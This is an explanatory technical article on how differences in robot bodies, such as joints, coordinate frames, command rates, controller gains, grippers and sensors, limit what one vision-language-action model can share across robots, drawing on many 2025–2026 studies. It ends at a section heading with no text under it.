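# One model for many robots: how the variety of robot bodies limits what a robot foundation model can share

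## What does it mean for one model to control many robots?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and intend to reuse across many tasks and robots. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Google DeepMind introduced VLAs in July 2023 with RT-2. Its researchers took a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures, and trained it further on recordings of robots at work.

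An industrial robot normally runs a program that engineers wrote for that machine and that job. Developers of robot foundation models hope that a single set of learned weights can control a pair of light table-top arms, a robot on wheels and a heavy factory arm, and that what the model learns on one robot will help it control the others.

### One step of control

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the details of one such model, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters and controls a robot by repeating four steps:

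1. The model receives up to four camera images (one from the front, one from each wrist and, on mobile robots, one from the rear), a few earlier frames, the current joint angles and a text prompt. The prompt might give the task as "peel vegetables" and the immediate step as "pick up the peeler".
2. It outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 commands. Each command gives target positions for the joints, or a target position and orientation for the end effector, meaning the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm.
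3. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands. A low-level controller, which is software on the robot, turns each target into motor signals.
4. The model receives new images and joint angles and predicts a new chunk.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second of motion, and the model replaces it two or three times a second. The UR5e, a larger and heavier industrial arm, takes 20 a second, so a chunk covers two and a half seconds. Commands also differ in size. A command for one six-jointed arm with a gripper contains seven numbers, and a command for two such arms contains 14. Both the action space (the set of commands a model can send) and the observation space (the set of sensor readings it receives) change from robot to robot.

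Stopping partway through a chunk is a compromise. Tracking errors would add up if the robot executed the whole chunk without new sensor readings, but if it ran the model before every command, the delay would be too long and the motion jerky, as *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) explains. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies a robot's hardware settings, the earlier Physical Intelligence model π0.5 scored 0.929 at 100 commands a second when it replanned every five commands, as it normally does, but 0.490 when it had to finish each ten-command chunk.

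### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person drives the robot remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation, while a computer records the images, the joint readings and the commands. Training then adjusts the model so that the recorded commands become more probable given what the cameras showed and what the instruction was. In symbols, with o for the observation at time t, ℓ for the instruction and a for the next H commands, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the average of

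log π_θ(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

over all the recordings. This is behaviour cloning. Nothing in the formula refers to what happened to the vegetable. The model learns which numbers an operator sent to a particular robot in a particular scene, and the same scene in front of a different robot may call for different numbers.

Developers usually pretrain a model on broad data, then fine-tune it on data for a particular robot or task. Many papers call this second stage post-training. According to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), pretraining benefits from coverage of many scenes, objects and behaviours, while fine-tuning needs observations and actions that match the robot that will run the model.

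For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi's researchers pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people had recorded with handheld grippers, without a robot arm. They then used over 10,000 hours of data from several robots to connect what the model had learned to real robot bodies. With a further ten hours or less of data per task on average, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts across four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5.

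### Why developers pool robots

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, whereas robot data do not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out. Ma and colleagues put the entire public supply of teleoperated robot data at about 20,000 hours, which is a little over two years of continuous recording. *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) puts the training data for vision-language models on the order of 100,000 years, more than 40,000 times as much. Converting words and pictures into time is crude, but the gap would still be large even if the conversion were quite inaccurate.

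The hourly price of robot data is only part of the problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, report a quote of $117 for an hour of teleoperated data in China, and $290 in labour alone in North America. At those rates, recording the whole public supply again would cost roughly $2 million to $6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But collection is slow. DROID, a well-known public dataset, took 50 collectors 12 months to record 350 hours. Zhang and colleagues also note that the cost starts over with every new task, scene or viewpoint. A new robot adds to it, because somebody has to build, maintain and calibrate the machine and then record experts using it.

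So developers pool existing data, as the Open X-Embodiment project did when it combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and trained its RT-X models on robot data from several laboratories. To get more data, Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent rebuild tasks in simulation, at $107 an hour, and Ma and colleagues pretrained on video from cameras that people wore. But a human hand also differs from the target robot's body, so *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats people as one more kind of robot in the training mixture.

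### Embodiments, sources and targets

Robots differ in embodiment, which means the body, sensors, motors and low-level controller taken together. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) uses the word in this broad sense and points out that two arms of the same design can therefore differ in embodiment, because their calibration, payload or controller settings can differ. One arm's embodiment also changes over the years as its motors wear and its sensors drift. Morphology is a narrower term for physical structure alone, meaning the limbs, joints, link lengths and gripper.

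Cross-embodiment training means training one model on data from several embodiments. The source robots supply the data, and the target robot is the one the model has to work on. *UniLatent* (2026) uses close to the simplest possible setup. It trained a policy on 300 simulated demonstrations per task from one arm, the Franka Panda, then ran it on two others, the xArm7 and the Sawyer, with the task, camera and surroundings unchanged. This use is zero-shot because the policy had no demonstrations from either target.

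Few-shot use allows a small amount of data from the target robot. For instance, *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) pretrained a model on three source robots, then added 50 demonstrations per task from each target robot. This number was deliberately too small to cover the variety within each task, so that the score would reflect what the model had carried over from the source robots.

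Researchers use "zero-shot" for two different tests. In one, the model has no training data from the target robot. In the other, it has trained on the robot and on the task, but never on that robot doing that task. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses the second test. The model had already trained on the Piper-X arm, but its demonstrations of the five test tasks came only from a related arm, the Piper. The second test is presumably easier, since the model can learn how the robot responds to commands from data on other tasks. Ai, Christensen and Su want evaluations to distinguish the two tests. They add that readers can't tell much about the difficulty of a test on an "unseen" robot unless they are also told how it differs from the training robots.

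### A gain or a loss, compared with what?

Positive transfer means that data from other robots improve performance on the target robot compared with not using those data, and negative transfer means that they worsen it. Several different experiments can provide the baseline without those data, and the sign of the result can depend on which one is used.

The easiest baseline to beat is a model with no robot pretraining, fine-tuned on the same target data. Beating it shows that pretraining helped, but not that the variety of robots did. For example, Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on human video with no robots in it. After fine-tuning, its error in predicting robot actions was 35% lower on familiar tasks and 24% lower on new ones than that of a network without this pretraining.

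A more informative baseline is trained on all the target robot's data, including any available for pretraining, and on nothing from other robots. Transfer is positive if adding other robots' data raises the target robot's success rate above this baseline, and negative if it lowers it. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) makes this comparison for walking robots, which learned from recorded attempts and rewards instead of by pure imitation. When many of the recorded attempts were poor, two-legged robots did markedly worse when trained jointly than when each was trained alone. With expert recordings, joint training did as well as separate training.

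The hardest baseline to beat replaces the other robots' data (O) with an equal amount of extra data from the target robot (T′). S(T + O) versus S(T + T′) is the comparison that matters to a developer who can pay for a fixed number of hours of data and has to decide which robot to record.

Kareer and colleagues show that the last two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Their task was to clear a table by sorting items into a trash can or a bin. They recorded 400 demonstrations, about seven and a half hours, on a UR5 arm and used them to help train a policy for a different arm, made by ARX. Adding these data raised the policy's score, and so did adding human recordings, but neither helped as much as data from the ARX arm itself. In their direct comparison on this task, the score was 25% with human data and 65% with ARX data. The UR5 data therefore gave positive transfer by the usual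 definition, but were a poor substitute for the same effort spent recording on the ARX arm.

Reporting only the gain in success rate, or only the average across robots, can also mislead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends giving the absolute success rate and the results for each robot as well. A model that goes from 5% to 15% has tripled its success rate but still fails too often to be useful, and an average gain can hide a large loss on one robot. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the benefit of other robots' data depended on how much data the target robot already had, so it is hard to give a single figure for the gain from a given dataset.

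### What could carry over

The instruction "put the cup on the shelf" means the same thing for every robot. Recognising the cup and the shelf is nearly the same task, although cameras sit in different places and each robot's own arm appears in its images. Two robots could also move the cup along the same path, if both can reach all of it. The motor commands are the least likely to carry over, since they depend on each robot's joints, link lengths and controller.

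Ai, Christensen and Su list similar layers: the intended outcome of a command, spatial relations, the physical consequences of actions, and the coordination of joints. They offer this as one possible way to organise them, and argue that a model should learn what to share instead of relying on hand-designed formats. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division for human video, treating objects, scenes and the meaning of a task as transferable, but not body shape, head motion or personal style.

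The layers are less separate in practice than in theory. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that two movements that look alike can have different consequences at the point of contact, so even an object's visible motion is not safe to copy. Kareer and colleagues also tested which level of their system benefited from human data. The system has a high-level part that names the next step in words and a low-level part that produces the movement. When only the high-level part learned from human data, the low-level part carried out its commands wrongly and reached for spice bottles that were already on the tray. When only the low-level part learned from human data, the high-level part kept issuing commands to pick up a bottle that the robot had already picked up. Training both parts on human data worked best, which suggests that something useful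 carried over at each level and that sharing only the "meaning" of a task would have lost much of the benefit.

### Copying a motion or changing the plan

Sometimes the target robot can reproduce the source robot's gripper movement, or its pattern of contact with the object, using different joint angles. Ai, Christensen and Su call this motion-level transfer. In strategy-level transfer, the goal stays the same but the robot has to reach it in another way. In their example, one robot can unfold a garment by shaking it, while another can't move fast enough and does better to unfold the cloth slowly, one part after another. The two robots share the final state of the garment but very little of how it gets there, so the model has to relate the goal to what the robot can do.

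Some evidence suggests that current models can do this. Ai, Amin and colleagues trained π0.7 on demonstrations in which a small two-armed robot held a bag open with one arm and put a shirt into it with the other. On a single, taller UR5e arm, for which there was no data on this task, the model picked the shirt up and placed it in the bag. When folding shirts with two UR5e arms, it also gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had tilted the gripper. It is harder to tell whether the model worked out a new strategy. It had UR5e data from other tasks, and picking something up and putting it down is about the most common thing a robot arm does, so the model may have combined a known goal with a motion it had already learned for that arm. Ai, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that with a dataset this large, it is difficult to establish which tasks are truly new.

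Data from another robot add objects, rooms and tasks that the target robot's own recordings lack, but they also pair those scenes with commands, and sometimes whole strategies, that may be wrong for the target robot. To find out which effect is larger, an experiment must keep the target robot, its own data, the model and the amount of training fixed, and test whether adding data from more kinds of robot raises or lowers the success rate on the target. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of target data, different action formats and more or less similar bodies would show how the result depends on each.

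## Why does the same command produce different behaviour on different robots?

Suppose a model has learned on one arm to move the gripper 5 cm forward, then sends the same command to a different arm. The second arm's gripper may move in another direction, stop short, or arrive but fail to hold the object.

### Joints

Joint angles are the hardest commands to share. In *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame*, Xie, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out that joint angles differ between robots in both number and meaning. The UR5e has six joints and the Franka Panda has seven. The third number in a command bends the elbow on a UR5e. On a Franka, the third number rotates the upper arm and the fourth bends the elbow. Developers often pad the shorter list with zeros, as in the data behind *SCAP* (2026), a VLA pretraining method. This makes the lists equal in length, but the third number still moves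 a different part of the arm on each robot.

Many developers therefore command the position and orientation of the end effector and let software on the robot calculate the joint angles. This removes the joint mismatch, but a position must still be defined relative to a coordinate frame and for a particular point on the arm.

### Coordinate frames and reference points

Movement commands are usually given in the frame of the robot's own base. Suppose the x-axis of the source robot's base pointed towards the object, and the model commands a 5 cm move along x. If the target robot's base is mounted with a 90-degree rotation, the gripper moves 5 cm sideways and ends √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 cm from the intended point. With a 15-degree rotation, it ends 1.3 cm away.

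Moving a robot's base without turning it changes what absolute positions mean, but not relative movements. In the setup for *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of robots working near people, two identical Franka arms stand 82 cm apart and each records positions in its own base frame. If both bases face the same way, a cup halfway between them is 41 cm to the right of one arm and 41 cm to the left of the other, but "move 5 cm forward" means the same for both.

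Orientation errors can be harder to notice. Many datasets store orientations as quaternions, which are sets of four numbers, and *PrimeSim* (2026) notes that datasets order these numbers differently. With the real component first, "no rotation" is (1, 0, 0, 0). Software that expects the real component last reads the same numbers as a half-turn.

Datasets also differ in which point they record as the hand's position. Some use the flange, the plate where the gripper attaches to the arm, and others use a point between the fingertips. Suppose the model commands a 10-degree wrist turn that should leave the fingertips in place. If the controller turns the hand about the flange, fingertips 15 cm from the flange move by 2 × 15 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 cm, which is enough to miss a pen.

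An audit of the data for *SCAP* indicates how common these differences are. Of the 9,843 hours its developers kept, about 70% store end-effector poses relative to the robot's base or torso, 23% relative to a head camera and 3% relative to the room or simulated scene. For another 3%, the developers could not determine the frame. Two releases of the AgiBot World dataset series use different frames and reference points. The developers started with 14,676 hours and discarded a third, including 2,421 hours with no end-effector data and 2,001 hours they could not validate.

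In principle, geometry can correct all of this if someone has recorded the frames and offsets, so the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) recommends storing them with every dataset. Xie and colleagues go further and convert actions to the camera's frame. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) left the frames unaligned for the RT-X models and acknowledged that the same action vector could produce very different motions on different robots.

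### Absolute and relative commands

The number 0.05 can mean "go to the point 5 cm from the origin", "move 5 cm from here" or "move at 5 cm a second". On a robot that takes 20 commands a second, the velocity command moves the gripper a quarter of a centimetre before the next command arrives. The RT-X training data included absolute positions, relative positions and velocities. The researchers normalised the values separately for each dataset. This gives the numbers similar ranges, but *Physical AI* points out that they still represent different kinds of instruction.

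A "relative" command can be measured from the gripper's actual position or from the previous target. Suppose the model sends ten steps of 5 cm, and the controller covers only 80% of the remaining distance before each new command arrives. If the robot measures each step from the gripper's actual position, it loses 1 cm per step and ends 10 cm short. If it adds each step to the previous target, the unfinished distance carries over, and the shortfall levels off at 1.25 cm. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) treats this choice as an adjustable setting. In the study, people operating the robot chose the setting themselves during practice.

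A model that outputs a whole chunk of commands has a third option, which is to express every command relative to the robot's position at the start of the chunk. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this with expressing each command relative to the one before. Adding up k successive steps can magnify prediction errors by up to about (2k + 1)/π, which is 32 times for a chunk of 50. Measuring from the start of the chunk doesn't magnify them, and this method scored roughly ten percentage points higher on average in tests on a real arm.

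Implemented this way, relative commands also scored higher than absolute ones across the robots and tasks tested. With the stronger type of model and joint commands, the average score was 88.0 for relative commands and 79.6 for absolute ones. Developers therefore have good reason to use relative commands, even though these are more sensitive to a controller that falls short.

### Command rate

The same motion also produces different command values at different command rates. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation*, note that recordings in Open X-Embodiment range from 3 to 50 commands a second. If a gripper moves at 5 cm a second and receives five commands a second, the tenth command comes after two seconds and specifies a point 10 cm from the start. At 20 commands a second, the tenth comes after half a second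 and specifies a point 2.5 cm from the start.

Guo and colleagues prove that a model trained to minimise squared error on such a mixture will average the two. Here it would predict 6.25 cm, which matches neither recording. On a curved path, the average could lie off the path. More data or a larger model would not help. But the proof assumes that the same observation can come with either rate. If each robot always uses one rate and the cameras show which robot it is, the model can learn a separate rule for each, although it then shares less between them.

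Developers can define chunks by duration instead of number of commands, as in *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), or resample the recordings to a common rate. Neither makes a slow arm respond like a fast one. If a robot executes a sequence of positions at a higher rate than intended, its arm has to move faster, as *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) explains.

### How the controller responds

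Even with frames, reference points and rates aligned, a command is still only a request. The low-level controller that receives it usually behaves roughly like a spring and a damper at each joint. Bronars and colleagues write the motor torque as

τ = K_p(q_d − q) + K_d(q̇_d − q̇) + g(q)

where q is the measured joint angle, q_d is the target, a dot marks velocity and g(q) compensates for the arm's own weight. The gains K_p and K_d set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damping.

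The controller acts like a spring, so it can push only when the target differs from the actual angle. If holding an object takes an extra 5 newton-metres at a joint with stiffness K_p, the target has to stay 5/K_p beyond the actual angle. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, this gap is 0.05 radians, or 3 cm at a gripper 60 cm away. With a stiffness of 400, it is only 0.75 cm at the gripper. An operator who sees the arm sag will move the target further, so the recording will contain a larger command for the same motion.

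To test whether this affects learning, Bronars and colleagues simulated nearly identical motions under different gains, calculated the position commands each setting needed, and trained a policy on each set. Success rates varied considerably and were highest with soft, heavily damped controllers. Since the motions were almost the same, the difference must come from the commands and how the controllers responded to the policy's errors.

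Published datasets rarely report controller gains. Bronars and colleagues inferred that stiff settings are common because measured joint angles closely followed the commanded ones in DROID and several Open X-Embodiment datasets. But Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report in *SPACE* that robots throughout DROID moved less than commanded. Both could be right, because Lee and colleagues studied end-effector commands, which software has to convert into joint targets, and some of the commanded motion may be lost in that conversion.

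### Reach, gripper shape and contact

Sometimes no correction to the numbers can make two robots behave the same way. An arm that extends 65 cm cannot reach a cup 80 cm away. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) shifts the coordinates of its datasets to make different robots' workspaces comparable, but this doesn't change how far each arm can reach. Near the edge of its reach, an arm may also move less than usual for the same command.

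Grippers differ in their maximum opening and their length, the two parameters that *Inference-stage Adaptation-projection Strategy Adapts Diffusion Policy to Cross-manipulators Scenarios* (2025) uses to describe them. A gripper that opens to 8 cm can't fit around a 10 cm box. Larger differences in shape call for a different grasp. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a two-jaw gripper almost never held an object stably when it was sent a policy's thumb and index-finger commands directly.

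The shape and alignment of a robot's fingertips also affect the result. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) used one policy to rotate objects in the hand and changed only the fingertips. A cylindrical fingertip aligned with the motion achieved 2.57 turns, while flat, spherical and differently aligned ones stayed below 1.7. The policy had never trained with the fingertip that performed best, so hardware that is new to a policy can also make a task easier.

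The survey *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates aligning the control interface from getting physical contact to work.

### Cameras, joint readings and touch

The model's inputs also vary between robots. If a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a gripper that moves 5 cm sideways shifts by 60 pixels in the image when it is 50 cm away, and by 30 pixels when it is one metre away. If the camera faces the robot, the gripper moves the other way in the image. A model trained with a fixed camera can come to rely on that camera's relationship between movement and image shift, although training with varied viewpoints can weaken this dependence. Robots also have different numbers of cameras, and if a robot has no wrist camera, its hand may block the view of the object at the moment of grasping.

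Joint readings, like joint commands, differ between robots in number and meaning. A reading of "half open" means 4 cm on a gripper that opens to 8 cm, and 7 cm on one that opens to 14 cm. Small calibration errors add to these differences. If a shoulder sensor is off by one degree, the calculated position of a gripper 80 cm away is off by 1.4 cm.

Touch is harder to align because the signal depends on where the sensor sits and how it works. If something pushes sideways on a tool's tip with a force of 2 newtons, a sensor at the wrist measures a torque of 0.3 newton-metres when the tip is 15 cm away and 0.5 when it is 25 cm away. A pad on the fingertip instead registers pressure at one spot. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) ranks transfer between sensors from easiest to hardest: to another unit of the same model, to a different optical design, and to a sensor that works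 on another physical principle. Even transfer between units of the same model can fail because of manufacturing variation, according to *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026).

In *TACTX*, Park, Bhadang and colleagues (2026) tried the hardest kind of transfer, between optical, magnetic and resistive sensors. They mounted a different sensor on each finger of a gripper, recorded both during the same grasps, and trained a network to produce matching descriptions of each contact from either sensor. Policies that used these descriptions succeeded in 45.9% of attempts after a change of sensor, compared with 27.5% for policies that used only vision. The touch signals clearly still helped after the change, although more than half of the attempts failed.

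### Which mismatches cost the most?

*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) tested five public VLAs that control a simulated Franka Panda, changing one part of the setup at a time. The table gives the number of successes in 120 attempts.

| Change | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
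| UR5e arm, same gripper | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| Base frame turned 15 degrees | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Controller gain halved | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |
| OnRobot 2FG7 gripper, same arm | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

For every model except OpenVLA, replacing the whole arm hurt performance much less than replacing the gripper. This is not very surprising, because all five models command the end effector, so their commands take the same form regardless of the number of joints. The researchers also started the new arm with its gripper in nearly the same place. A real UR5e would probably do worse because it would have its own controller.

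Rotating the base frame badly hurt the four models that use relative commands. X-VLA, which outputs absolute targets, performed almost as well as before. This is presumably because of how the simulation interprets those targets, since absolute positions in a rotated frame should also send the robot to the wrong place. Hwang and colleagues largely repaired the damage without retraining by sending six small test motions to the original and the altered robot, comparing the responses and correcting the commands accordingly. This raised the four models' scores to between 87 and 114.

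A weaker controller affected π0.5 most, because its stored settings have it execute 50 commands before it receives a new image. Hwang and colleagues found that executing fewer commands between images compensated for the gain errors they tested, but not for the rotated frame. If the arm moves in the right direction but stops short, the model can use the next image to finish the movement.

A new gripper looks and behaves differently from the original, so either difference could explain the gripper result. To separate them, Hwang and colleagues gave the original gripper the appearance of the new one, then gave the new gripper the appearance of the original. With only the appearance changed, X-VLA succeeded in 0 of 100 attempts and π0.5 in 2. With only the physics changed, they succeeded in 43 and 35. The change in physics did more harm to the other two models with a wrist camera. GR00T scored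 72 with the new appearance and 29 with the new physics, and τ0-VLA scored 49 and 9.

So contact only partly explains what goes wrong when someone changes a gripper. For some models, most of the problem is the change in what the wrist camera sees. The physical change also combines several differences, since the new gripper is 42 mm longer and puts the camera farther from the object during grasping. These models had been fine-tuned for one simulated robot, so their near-total failures may overstate how badly a model trained with many grippers would fail.

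### SPACE: predicting the motion instead of the command

Lee and colleagues focused on the controller. Instead of the recorded command u, their policy learns to predict how far the end effector actually moved,

Δp_t = p_{t+1} − p_t

where p is the measured position and orientation. Any robot that records its end-effector pose can supply this, even if nobody saved the commands.

The target robot still needs a command, and sending Δp directly would make it stop short. SPACE therefore adds a small adapter for each robot that computes the command as u = WΔp + b. The robot makes ten random motions of 50 steps each, which takes about a minute, and linear regression finds the W and b that best relate its movements to its commands. While the robot works, the adapter compares each command with the resulting movement and adjusts W and b.

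In the clearest test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from a UR5 arm only and ran it on a Franka Research 3, which had to sweep a cloth to one side of a table. The policy trained on the UR5's commands under-reached and scored 0%, while the one trained on measured changes of position scored 92%. The researchers also replayed recorded UR5 motions on the Franka with no model involved. The original commands gave average position errors of 12 to 17 cm, depending on the task, and the measured motions and the adapter reduced these to about 2 cm or less.

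They then kept the robot model the same and trained on a task in which a Franka lifts a box onto a desk:

| Condition | Policy trained on commands | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 98% | 96% |
| Another Franka of the same model | 18% | 84% |
| Box weighs 530 g instead of 90 g | 0% | 92% |
| Controller stiffness halved | 25% | 95% |
| Controller stiffness raised by half | 0% | 100% |

The two Frankas were made in 2022 and 2024 and ran the same controller software, yet one policy's score fell from 98% to 18% between them. This suggests that a robot's model name is a poor guide to whether its data will transfer. The equal scores on the original robot show that SPACE had no general advantage on this task.

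Co-training gave a similar result. For each of three tasks, Lee and colleagues combined 20 Franka demonstrations with 250 from the UR5. SPACE scored 30 percentage points higher on average than co-training on commands. It also beat training on the Franka demonstrations alone in every task, so the UR5 data helped once the labels described motion. In another task, the researchers combined 550 recordings from a handheld gripper with ten from the robot. Using measured motion for both raised the success rate by 50 points compared with using commands for the robot's recordings.

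The policies needed the adapter as well as the changed labels. In the cross-robot tests, policies that sent their predicted motions straight to the Franka scored 0% on every task. On the box task, an adapter that never updated its initial calibration scored 15%.

The tests with a second Franka, a heavier box and different stiffness isolate how a robot responds to commands, because almost everything else stays the same. The cloth test changes more at once, but it provides little evidence about grippers because sweeping a cloth doesn't require a precise grasp.

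SPACE doesn't correct several of the other mismatches. Its adapter learns only from the target robot, so if the source robot's base had faced another way, the model would predict a movement in the wrong direction and the adapter would carry it out accurately. A difference between flange and fingertip would also go uncorrected. The adapter can't extend an arm's reach, and it converts only the end effector's movements, not the gripper's opening and closing.

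The most serious omission from measured motion is contact force. Suppose a robot wipes a table by aiming 1 cm below the surface, with a controller stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. It presses with 5 newtons, but its measured downward movement is zero. A model trained on measured motion learns to touch the table but not how hard to press. The original command contained that information, but only for a robot with the same stiffness. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same command would press with 20 newtons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same displacement can involve different forces and suggest that future policies could predict force as well.

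The adapter's updates could even make unexpected contact worse. The update rule cannot distinguish a controller that undershoots from an arm that has hit something. In both cases the arm has moved less than requested, so the adapter increases the next command.

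## Why can training on more kinds of robot make a shared model worse?

When developers pool recordings from several robots, nearly identical scenes can be paired with different commands, and a single set of weights has to fit them all. If the model lacks the information to identify which robot it is controlling, no weights can produce the right command for every robot. Even with that information, weight changes that improve its control of one robot can worsen its control of another.

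### When the input doesn't reveal the robot

Suppose the bases of two robots face opposite ways, so that reaching the same cup takes a move of +5 cm along the x-axis for robot A and −5 cm for robot B. If the camera shows only the cup, the model gets the same image from both robots. If it is trained to minimise squared error on equal amounts of data from each, its best prediction is 0, which leaves both grippers where they started, 5 cm from the cup.

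To put this generally, let o be the observation, R the robot, a the recorded action and m_R(o) the average correct action for robot R given that observation. The best single prediction is the mean of a given o. By the law of total variance, its expected squared error is

Var(a | o) = E[Var(a | o, R) | o] + Var(m_R(o) | o)

The first term on the right is the variation within each robot's demonstrations, which would remain even with a separate model for each robot. The last term is the variance of the correct average action across robots. This is the extra error from not knowing which robot is in use, and it is 25 cm² in the example. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model can reduce it, as with the mixed command rates that Guo and colleagues analysed.

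The robot with less data has the larger extra error. If 80% of the data come from robot A, the best prediction is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 cm. Robot A is now off by 2 cm and robot B by 8 cm. The average extra squared error falls from 25 to 16 cm², so the training loss is lower even though robot B does worse.

Many current VLAs are generative, meaning they learn the distribution of recorded actions and sample from it instead of predicting the mean. With equal data from each robot, such a model would output +5 half the time and −5 the other half. Each robot would get either the right command or the other robot's command, which is 10 cm off. The average squared error would be 50 cm², twice that of predicting 0, but the robot would sometimes reach the cup. A model that samples two or three times a second might also send the arm back and forth, unless earlier frames show it how the arm responded.

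This extra error disappears if the input identifies the robot, because m_R(o) then has only one possible value. The input usually contains plenty of clues, such as the shape of the arm in the image, the number of joint readings or a label in the prompt, so a model should have little trouble telling a UR5e from a Franka.

Two robots of the same model are harder to tell apart, but they can respond differently to the same commands. Lee and colleagues replayed one recorded series of commands on two Franka arms. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the arm used for the recording and 32.6 mm on the other. An image of the arms probably wouldn't show this difference. The DROID dataset pools recordings from many Franka units. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 6,614 DROID recordings of tasks with a marker, training on measured motion instead of velocity commands raised success rates by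 80 and 84 percentage points on two tasks. Ambiguous training data probably explain only part of this gap, because their method also adjusts commands to the robot during the test.

A model can also learn to identify the robot from the wrong clue. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a finding by Xing and colleagues (2025) that when the datasets in a mixture are narrow and unlike each other, policies learn shortcut features that separate the datasets, and generalise badly. For example, if every UR5e recording shows a wooden table and every Franka recording a white one, the model can use the colour of the table to choose the right kind of command during training. It could then choose UR5e commands for a Franka at a wooden table.

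Even a reliable label may not be enough. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), one policy controls teams of differently built bodies that move objects together. It succeeded in 93.0% of attempts when it received a physical description of each body, 84.0% when it received an identity number instead, and 80.5% with neither. The number identifies which training body the policy is controlling, so ambiguity can't explain the nine-point gap between the number and the description. Presumably the description helps because the network can use it to work out which bodies are alike, and therefore where it can reuse what it has learned.

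### Opposing gradients

Training adjusts a model's weights θ in small steps. The gradient g of a robot's loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. With two robots, one step is

θ′ = θ − η(w_A g_A + w_B g_B)

where η is the step size and w_A and w_B are the importance given to each robot. For a small step, the change in robot A's loss is approximately

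ΔL_A ≈ g_A · (θ′ − θ) = −η(w_A‖g_A‖² + w_B g_A · g_B)

The first term in the brackets always lowers A's loss. The second depends on the inner product of the two gradients, and if that product is negative, B's share of the step raises A's loss.

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. With w_A = w_B = 1, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so robot A improves half as fast as it would alone. With w_B = 3, the bracket is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so robot A gets worse at half the rate it would have improved alone. Robot B and the total loss still improve, so a developer who watches only the total will not notice. Such weights can arise by accident if training draws examples in proportion to the number of recordings, because a robot with three times as many recordings then gets three times the weight.

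Two robots whose gradients have a negative inner product may still be able to share a model. In the earlier example, robot A needs +5 and robot B needs −5. If the model's only parameter is a number θ that it always outputs, the two gradients point in opposite directions whenever θ is between −5 and 5, and training with equal weights settles at θ = 0. Adding a label r, equal to +1 for robot A and −1 for robot B, and a second parameter φ changes the output to θ + φr. Robot A's gradient is then proportional to (1, 1) and robot B's to (1, −1), so their inner product is zero. Training reaches θ = 0 and φ = 5, which gives the correct output for both robots.

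So one label and one extra parameter remove the conflict here. In a large network, the conflict may persist because the input lacks a usable label, the network has too few parameters to represent all the robots' solutions, or training hasn't yet found a way to separate these solutions. *Being-H0.5* (2026), which introduces a VLA trained on human and robot data, calls the problem "morphological interference" and warns that it can slow training and produce unstable or averaged motion on complex robots.

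Measurements of gradient conflict need a baseline, because gradients from small batches are noisy and pure noise would make half of all cosines negative. In *MorphAct*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured gradients in π0.5 on 65 simulated tasks, comparing tasks instead of robots. In the part of the network that produces actions, gradients from two different tasks conflicted (had a negative cosine) in 48% of comparisons. Gradients from two batches of the same task did so almost as often, in 43%.

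Liu and colleagues also made 260 separate one-step updates, each based on data from one task. Every update lowered the loss on the data it came from but raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the other 64 tasks, with a median of 32. Some interference is therefore normal whenever a model learns several things at once, and models often learn them anyway. Finding out whether interference does lasting damage requires comparing finished models.

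### Sixteen walking robots

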